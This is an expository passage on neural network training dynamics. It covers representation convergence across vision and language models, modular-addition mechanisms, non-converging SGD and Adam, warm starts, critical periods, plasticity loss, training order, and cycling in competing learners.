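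Two representations can also have the same neighbours but different distances. If three inputs lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one network and at 0, 1 and 10 in another, the neighbour overlap is 1 but the CKA is 0.94.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models on about a thousand captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the images the vision models represented as similar. But the highest score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated representations and 1 for perfect agreement. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

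### Why larger models can look more alike

Similarity scores can rise with model size even if the representations have nothing in common. One cause is width. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after randomly shuffling which image goes with which caption:

√(D_A D_B)/(m − 1)

where D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two representations use. With 1,024 inputs, two representations with 100 effective dimensions each score 0.10 by chance, and two with 500 score 0.49. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on the number of dimensions.

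Depth also raises the scores. Researchers usually can't tell which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer network gives 288 pairs, and comparing a 24-layer network with a 48-layer network gives 1,152. Because the scores are noisy, the highest one tends to increase with the number of pairs.

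Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times. Each shuffle matches the images with the wrong captions, in the same way for every layer, and they again record the highest score over all pairs of layers. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and convert the real score s into

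(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A perfect score is still 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the increase in CKA with model size within families largely disappeared. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs they represent as close to each other, but not in the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because networks with the same distances between inputs must also have the same neighbours. The calibrated CKA results remove evidence for the Platonic hypothesis but do not show that it is false.

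### Disagreement about global structure

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each of two networks, the inputs are connected by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. The measure counts the links the two trees share.

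After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You and colleagues then reduced the credit for each shared link according to how much its length differed between the two models. At one setting, where a 10% difference cut the credit by about 60%, the average score fell to 35% of its original value, compared with 39% for a version of neighbour overlap with the same penalty. Stricter penalties were bound to lower the scores, but they also weakened the increase with model size. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relationships between inputs at both local and global scales, but much less on distances.

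Shi and colleagues question how much global structure this measure captures. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. The other links, which connect separate clusters, also overlapped more than expected by chance in most pairs of models, but they could not establish that this overlap increases with model size.

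They also argue that calibration may have removed the trend that Gröger and colleagues looked for in CKA. A larger model can have a better-matching layer and still get a lower calibrated score, because the threshold depends mainly on the layers with the most effective dimensions, which need not be the layers that match best. For example, if the highest score rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.60 in a large one while the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

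Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the average correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA score with a vision model.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last one, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. This supports their view that global convergence is still an open question, but the evidence for a global trend is weak too. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three model sizes each. When the middle layer's activity was normalised differently, the BLOOMZ trends reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

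### Broad categories and fine detail

Neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs the researchers use. Among a thousand varied images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions, the closest match may be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same model of car for a language model, so the two can differ even when both matches are reasonable.

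In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. Among recent language models, greater ability no longer brought much more agreement with vision models, even in the original setup. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

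Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to a change in the test. If k stays at ten while the number of images grows, each image's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the test becomes harder. If k grows in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stays roughly stable, as Koepke and colleagues also found. The two groups mostly agree on the measurements but interpret the fall differently.

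The same test is useful for comparing runs of one language model. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 images, again using ten neighbours. Each time the number of images doubled, the overlap would halve for unrelated representations. It typically fell by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between two different vision models, and by less than 1% between Pythia models with 410 million weights pretrained from different random seeds. Two runs with the same architecture, data and objective can therefore agree about as well on fine detail as on broad categories, although this result comes from only four pairs of runs.

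In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated Pythia pretraining on a larger scale, training five sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each. Training followed a very consistent course across seeds, apart from a few outliers. This is compatible with the variation among fine-tuned BERT models, since runs can progress at the same pace and still learn different shortcuts on a narrow task.

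### Two ways to add on a clock face

Mechanisms are easiest to compare when the task is small enough for researchers to work out each step a trained network takes. One such task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers a and b, both less than p, and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p is 12 and 9 + 5 = 2.

Trained networks often solve this by arranging the numbers around a circle. They place the number a at an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 360°/p. An algorithm called the Clock then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as

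cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 3 lie at 30° and 90°, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 60°. Doubling this angle gives 120°, the position of 4. The numbers 8 and 8 have their midpoint at 240°, and doubling that gives 480°, which is again the position of 4. Two opposite slices of the circle therefore lead to the same answer, hence the name Pizza. In this algorithm, the score for each answer is

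|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If a and b are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and gives no direction. Networks solve this problem by using several circles with different values of w, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Both algorithms can be correct for every possible pair of numbers, but only the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between a and b, so researchers can distinguish the algorithms by their scores but not by their accuracy. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned from the same training data. Some networks used several algorithms in parallel, and others learned more complicated ones.

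In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the question to other mathematical groups, which are sets of operations, such as rotations, with a rule for combining any two. They concluded that networks with different architectures use one general algorithm, but that the components they use and the order in which these develop vary from run to run. In modular addition, the components are circles around which the network arranges the numbers. If the modulus is prime, the circles differ only in the order of the numbers, so two runs that use different circles can still have the same mechanism once the numbers are relabelled.

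*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the apparently different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm. In this account, different groups of neurons each narrow down the possible answers, and the network combines this partial information. This is compatible with the results of Zhong and colleagues, since two networks can use the same general algorithm with different arithmetic on each circle.

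### Agreement from shared data and objectives

Networks can have similar representations simply because they solve similar problems with similar data. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also describe an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically.

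In this case, a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. The best representation gives two observations, x and x′, a dot product equal to

log [P(x, x′)/(P(x)P(x′))]

plus a constant. The fraction says how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Suppose that rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as chance would predict. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one piece of text, this ratio is the same for both kinds of data. A vision model and a language model that reach the optimum will then both represent the connection as log 4, apart from the constant.

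Networks' representations agree only if their training data share statistics and their objectives match. Agreement fails if the data contain different information. For example, Huh and colleagues note that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in an image. Agreement can also fail if the objectives differ. Shi and colleagues analysed two different objectives in a simplified model and proved that, with enough data, both produce the same ordering of distances between inputs but not the same distances. Each input would therefore have the same nearest neighbours in both networks, but the networks' CKA would stay below 1 even with unlimited data.

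The training method also affects whether representations recur across runs. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. Under gradient flow, these networks preserve an imbalance between their two layers, just as the two-weight network preserves a² − b². With several hidden units, the imbalance can stretch some directions of the representation more than others, which changes the distances. Without a weight penalty, none of 500 pairs of runs met the criteria for matching neighbours or distances, even with unlimited data. With a weight penalty, the runs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 training examples. The results were less clear for ordinary image classifiers. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs met the criterion for neighbours even without the penalty, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

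Today's large models also share much of their training, so their similarity is weak evidence that any capable system would develop the same representations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to build systems that resemble human intelligence and suit the available hardware. They also found that vision models trained on images with captions agreed more with language models than other vision models did, but that this agreement fell after fine-tuning on image classification. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the measured similarity also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. Even perfect agreement would not show that the shared representation is accurate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that networks may have similar internal structures because they have all learned the same spurious correlation.

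## Training when data or objectives change

In some training runs, the weights never reach a fixed point. They can keep moving even when the loss function is fixed, or because the data changes partway through or the objective depends on other learners that are also changing. Convergence then has to be defined differently, for example as a steady average loss, a bounded distance behind a moving target, or an average over past versions of the model that settles down.

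### Weights that keep moving on a fixed loss

SGD with a constant learning rate keeps changing the weights if no single set of weights gives every training example a zero gradient. Take a model with one weight w and two equally common examples with targets y of 0 and 2, where the loss on each is ½(w − y)². The average loss is lowest at w = 1, but neither example has a zero gradient there, so an update with a batch of one moves w away. In the long run, w has a mean of 1 and a variance of η/(2 − η), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, w is typically about 0.23 from the minimum, however long training lasts. The distribution of w still converges, and so does the loss averaged over that distribution.

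Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, found that the weights of large networks also fail to settle. They trained ResNet-101, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, and Transformer-XL, a language model, on the text dataset WT103. In both cases the training loss levelled off while the gradient stayed well above zero. Smaller learning rates made the gradient on ImageNet larger, and training for 300 passes through the data instead of 90 did not make it smaller. On CIFAR-10, where the network could fit its training data, the gradient did go to zero.

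The loss can stop falling while its gradient is still large, because curvature and noise cancel the progress. If g is the gradient for one batch, the slope lowers the average loss by about η‖∇L‖² per step and curvature raises it by about ½η²E[gᵀHg]. The loss levels off when these two amounts are equal. Zhang and colleagues use a rough version of this balance to connect their results with the edge of stability.

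They also prove that, for suitable starting weights, the average change in loss per step tends to zero. This guarantee is weak because it holds whenever the loss stays within fixed limits. The changes over n steps then add up to no more than a constant, so their average tends to zero as n grows, whether the loss is high or low and even if the average loss never approaches a limit.

Weights can also move a long way without affecting accuracy. In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) trained a convolutional network with about 820,000 weights on MNIST for 200 passes through the data. Its error reached zero by the 100th pass, but the weights kept moving. Lipton concludes that the weights travel through large flat regions. However, the loss can keep falling after the error reaches zero, and the training used a weight penalty and dropout (switching off random units), so some of the movement may have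 been ordinary descent.

In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto argue that the most likely paths of SGD in deep networks resemble closed loops rather than random motion around a stationary point.

Even if the weights never settle, two training runs can have the same long-run statistics. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) suggests that runs from different starts probably do not have the same long-run averages in weight space, but finds that some properties of the learned function can have the same long-run distribution from any start. Training would then be path dependent in its weights but not in those properties.

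### Adam can settle at the wrong point

With Adam, a weight can converge to the worst allowed value, even on a convex problem. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives an example with a single weight x, restricted to values between −1 and 1. The loss at each step is a straight line whose slope cycles through C, −1 and −1, with C greater than 2. The slopes add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best fixed choice is x = −1 and the worst is x = 1.

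Adam divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The constant β₂ sets how long past gradients affect v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. The constant β₁, which controls the averaging of the gradients themselves, is zero in this example. For C = 3, Reddi and colleagues set β₂ to 0.1, so past gradients lose their influence very quickly. On the steep step, v rises to about 8.2, and the weight moves down by 3/√8.2, or 1.05 times the learning rate. Over the next two steps, v falls to 1.7 and then 1.1, and the weight moves up by 0.76 and then 0.97 times the learning rate. The weight therefore moves up overall in every cycle and ends at 1.

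Theorists measure this failure by regret, which is the total loss over a run minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For SGD with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the average regret per step goes to zero on convex problems like this one. Adam's average regret in the example approaches 2/3.

A longer memory fixes this example. With β₂ = 0.99, v stays close to 3.7, so the steep step moves the weight down by 1.56 times the learning rate, while the other two together move it up by only 1.05 times. The weight then reaches −1. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. If the problem is set before β₁ and β₂ are chosen, Adam converges when β₂ is close enough to 1 and β₁ is less than √β₂. In general it only gets near stationary points, but it reaches them if all the batch gradients are zero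 there. Smaller batches require a larger β₂.

Reddi and colleagues, by contrast, fix the settings first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those settings. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extend this result to every fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1, and to AdamW, Muon and other variants. They use slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, with δ small enough for the chosen settings. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.99, for instance, δ = 0.005 makes Adam fail, but the average regret, 2δ/3, is only about 0.003 per step. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every problem, but the failure used to prove it can be very mild.

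### When the target flips

Suppose the two-weight network has learned the target 1 and the target then changes to −1, so the loss becomes ½(ab + 1)². Networks with weights (1, 1) and (2.06, 0.49) compute the same function on the first task, but under gradient flow only the second network can learn the new target. The network that starts at (1, 1) keeps a equal to b, so its output can never become negative. Both weights shrink towards zero, and the run stalls at the saddle with a loss of 0.5. The network that starts at (2.06, 0.49) keeps its imbalance of 3.99, so a never falls below about 2. The weight b changes sign, and the run ends at (2.06, −0.49) with zero loss.

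Training fails completely only if the weights are exactly equal, but nearly equal weights cause a long delay. If the network learned the first task from random initial weights of about 0.01, its imbalance is typically about 0.0002. The output then takes about 10 units of training time to fall from 1 to −0.5, compared with about 0.3 units when starting from weights of (2.06, 0.49).

Gradient flow preserves the imbalance, so if the target keeps flipping, each flip takes the same time to learn. This fits with *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), which argues that deep linear networks do not lose their ability to learn new tasks. With finite steps, however, each flip reduces the imbalance, and at η = 0.1 the delay grows by roughly a tenth each time unless noise pushes the weights apart again.

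### Warm starts

New data often arrive after a network has been trained. Continuing training from the existing weights, called a warm start, saves time but can reduce accuracy. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half a dataset until they converged, then on all of it. They compared these with networks trained on all the data from fresh random weights. The table shows accuracy on held-out images for two kinds of model trained with Adam.

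| Dataset | ResNet-18, fresh start | ResNet-18, warm start | Logistic regression, fresh start | Logistic regression, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% | 10.2% | 9.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% | 22.4% | 22.2% |

On CIFAR-10, warm-started ResNets fitted the training data as well as fresh ones, so their lower test accuracy comes from which solution they found. Warm starting did not significantly harm logistic regression, which has a convex loss. For a ResNet, a few initial passes through half the dataset were enough to lower final accuracy. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size eliminated this loss of accuracy, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch, and their final weights bore little relation to the warm start.

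This is path dependence in predictions by the earlier definition, because the final phase uses the same data and settings after both histories. The size of the effect may depend on the simple training setup. Ash and Adams used no data augmentation (random alterations of the images) or learning-rate schedule, and their ResNets were much less accurate than the CIFAR-10 networks in Jordan's experiment.

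Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight by a constant below 1 and adds a little noise before training continues. It closed the gap in several settings while keeping much of the time saved. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), shrinking alone would not help with the flipped target, because the weights would stay equal. The noise would make them unequal, so the network could escape the saddle.

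### Critical periods

Poor data early in training can do lasting damage even if good data follow. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, modelled their experiment on cataracts in infancy, which can permanently impair eyesight if doctors remove them too late. They trained a network on blurred CIFAR-10 images, then for another 160 epochs (passes through the data) on sharp ones. If the blur lasted longer than 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, by up to a factor of three.

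They also tried blurring the images for only 40 epochs, at different points in training. The blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, and little or no damage when it began late. A falling learning rate could explain why networks fail to recover when the blur is removed late, but a critical period also appeared with a constant rate.

Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down images or permuted labels. Replacing the images with pure noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network adapts to the lack of fine detail in blurred images but learns nothing about images from noise.

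The effect grew with the depth of the network. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds that critical periods do not require nonlinear units, because they also occur in linear networks, where depth and the structure of the data determine them. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier research offered no systematic way to identify during training when a critical period occurs, and proposes one.

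### Loss of plasticity

After enough changes of task, a network can become worse at learning new ones. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two classes of ImageNet pictures. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear network, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

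In another experiment, the researchers taught a network to recognise five classes of CIFAR-100 images, then added five more at a time. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The first network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate by the time it had been trained on all 100.

A network can lose plasticity even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With constant friction between the ant's feet and the floor, performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant failed every time, and most of the network's hidden units had stopped responding. In reinforcement learning, the training data depend on the learner's own behaviour, so they can change even in a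 fixed environment.

Dohare and colleagues' best remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a tiny fraction of the least-used units with new random ones, which adds something like mutation and selection to gradient descent. In their own experiments, a penalty on large weights kept performance improving over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks without adding any noise. Their conclusion that sustained learning requires a random component of this kind therefore looks too strong.

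Larger networks keep their plasticity for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of 5 to 314 million weights (not counting word embeddings) on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with five billion tokens for each. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a fresh copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The models with 5 and 12 million weights got worse at learning it straight after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million did so only after the seventh. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% before it too began to decline.

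The researchers reset the optimiser before each new language, so the decline must come from the weights and not from out-of-date running averages. They estimate that larger models lose plasticity later, but that the delay grows less than proportionally with model size. They also found a decline when they mixed the languages instead of presenting them in turn. But the changes were at most a few per cent for the larger models, and all the models tested are far smaller than the leading language models, so the trend may not extend to models of that size.

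Continuing to train a network that has lost plasticity can work better than starting again. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a method of partial reinitialisation, found that longer pretraining made language models do worse in a second phase of pretraining. Unlike in the paper's image experiments, resetting all the weights still gave worse results than continuing, because the benefit of the knowledge in the old weights outweighed the loss of plasticity.

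### The order of training stages in language models

Training on the same data in a different order usually leads to different weights. Suppose a model with one weight starts at 0 and follows the gradient flow of ½(w − 1)² for one unit of time, then of ½(w + 1)² for another. It ends at −0.40. In the opposite order it ends at +0.40. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, give the general formula. For two losses with gradients ∇L₁ and ∇L₂ and Hessians H₁ and H₂, training on each for a short time t in the two possible orders gives endpoints that differ by about

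t²(H₂∇L₁ − H₁∇L₂)

Order makes no difference only if this expression is zero everywhere.

Rukhovich and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 model trained on English and Russian. They first trained it on equal amounts of both, then on more of one language for 4,000 steps and more of the other for another 4,000, so the totals stayed equal. The model generally did better on whichever language was more common at the end. In the cases they tabulate, the loss on each language changed by 0.004 to 0.035, compared with losses of about 3. They measured the losses immediately after the last stage, so the experiment does not show whether further training on an equal mixture would remove the difference.

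The order of training data may have little effect on the overall course of pretraining. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained Pythia models on text in random order and in three orders based on linguistic measures of difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each. Random order made training less stable in small models, but this difference narrowed with model size.

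A model can nevertheless retain information about the order of its training data. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on two datasets in turn, each with different aliases (substitute names), and then trained it to state which of the two stages some of the aliases came from. On aliases left out of this last step, the model was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not show that the model uses information about order in ordinary tasks.

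These results show that training order can leave detectable differences, but not that they are large or permanent. None of the three experiments reversed the order of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stages that developers commonly apply after pretraining.

### Learners that train against each other

If each learner's objective depends on what another does, the learners may circle a solution without reaching it, as in the earlier game where two players pull a product in opposite directions. Let one player choose x to make xy small and the other choose y to make it large. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither can gain by changing alone. If both take a gradient step at the same time,

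x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

and the new squared distance from the origin is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the players go round the origin about once every 63 steps and end each circuit 37% further away. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never reverse it. The distance stays constant only in gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. If the players take turns instead, each responding to the other's latest move, they stay on an ellipse and never reach the equilibrium.

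Selection produces the same behaviour in rock–paper–scissors. Suppose each member of a population always plays the same move, and let R, P and S be the shares that play rock, paper and scissors. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each type grows at a rate equal to its average payoff:

dR/dt = R(S − P), dP/dt = P(R − S), dS/dt = S(P − R)

The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product RPS never changes. If half the population starts by playing rock and a quarter plays each of the others, the product is 1/32. At the equilibrium, where every share is one third, the product is 1/27, so the population never reaches it. The population moves in a loop as paper spreads at the expense of rock, then scissors at the expense of paper, then rock at the expense of scissors. With separate generations instead of continuous growth, the product falls every generation and the population spirals outwards,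 like the players who move simultaneously.

Replacing gradients with selection therefore does not prevent cycling. The same problem can arise in self-play, where a learner trains against copies of itself, and in coevolution, where the fitness of one population depends on another, as with parasites and their hosts. Each new version may beat the last but lose to an older one. Two current opponents can each win about half their games against each other whether they are both improving or just cycling, so a test of progress needs a fixed set of opponents. Beating the previous version is better evidence of progress in games without such cycles of strategies.

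Two runs of such a process can follow the same loop but end with different networks because they stopped at different points on it. Someone comparing only the final networks would then mistake a difference in timing for a difference in solution.

### Guarantees that survive

Gradient descent can have low regret even when the loss changes at every step. Suppose all the losses are convex with slopes of at most G, and the weights stay within a region of diameter D. With a learning rate of D/(G√T), the total regret over T steps is at most DG√T, even if an opponent chooses the losses. The average regret per step is then at most DG/√T, which shrinks as T grows. But regret is measured against the best fixed weights, so it can be low even when the loss is high. If the target of a one-weight model alternates between 1 and −1, the best fixed weight is 0, so a model that stays at 0 has no regret but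 never matches either target.

In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, low regret also makes average play approach equilibrium. Restrict x and y in the product game to values between −1 and 1, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages over T steps. In hindsight, the best fixed choice for the first player would have given an average product of −|ȳ|, and the best for the second would have given |x̄|. Adding the two players' average regrets cancels the product they actually obtained, which leaves

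|x̄| + |ȳ| = (total regret of both players)/T ≤ 4/√T

After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.02, the averages of x and y are within 0.04 of the equilibrium, even if x and y are still circling. In continuous rock–paper–scissors, each strategy's share also averages one third over a full loop.

For neural networks, average play means choosing at random among past versions rather than averaging their weights. Averaging the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), for example, would give the saddle at (0, 0). Because average play uses past versions, it is a reason to keep them as opponents in self-play, although the regret bound assumes convex losses and so does not cover ordinary networks.

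If the target moves slowly, a learner can instead follow it with bounded error. Suppose the loss is ½(w − c)² and c moves by v at each step. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, the distance between w and c settles at v/η. With v = 0.01 and η = 0.1, this lag is 0.1. A larger learning rate shortens the lag but increases the random movement caused by noisy batches, so the best rate depends on how quickly the target moves.

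This guarantee also depends on where training starts. Suppose the two-weight network's target drifts from 1 to −1 at speed s. From (2.06, 0.49), a² + b² never falls below 3.99, and under gradient flow the output stays within s/3.99 of the target throughout. From (1, 1), the output follows the target down towards zero but cannot follow it below zero, however slowly the target moves.
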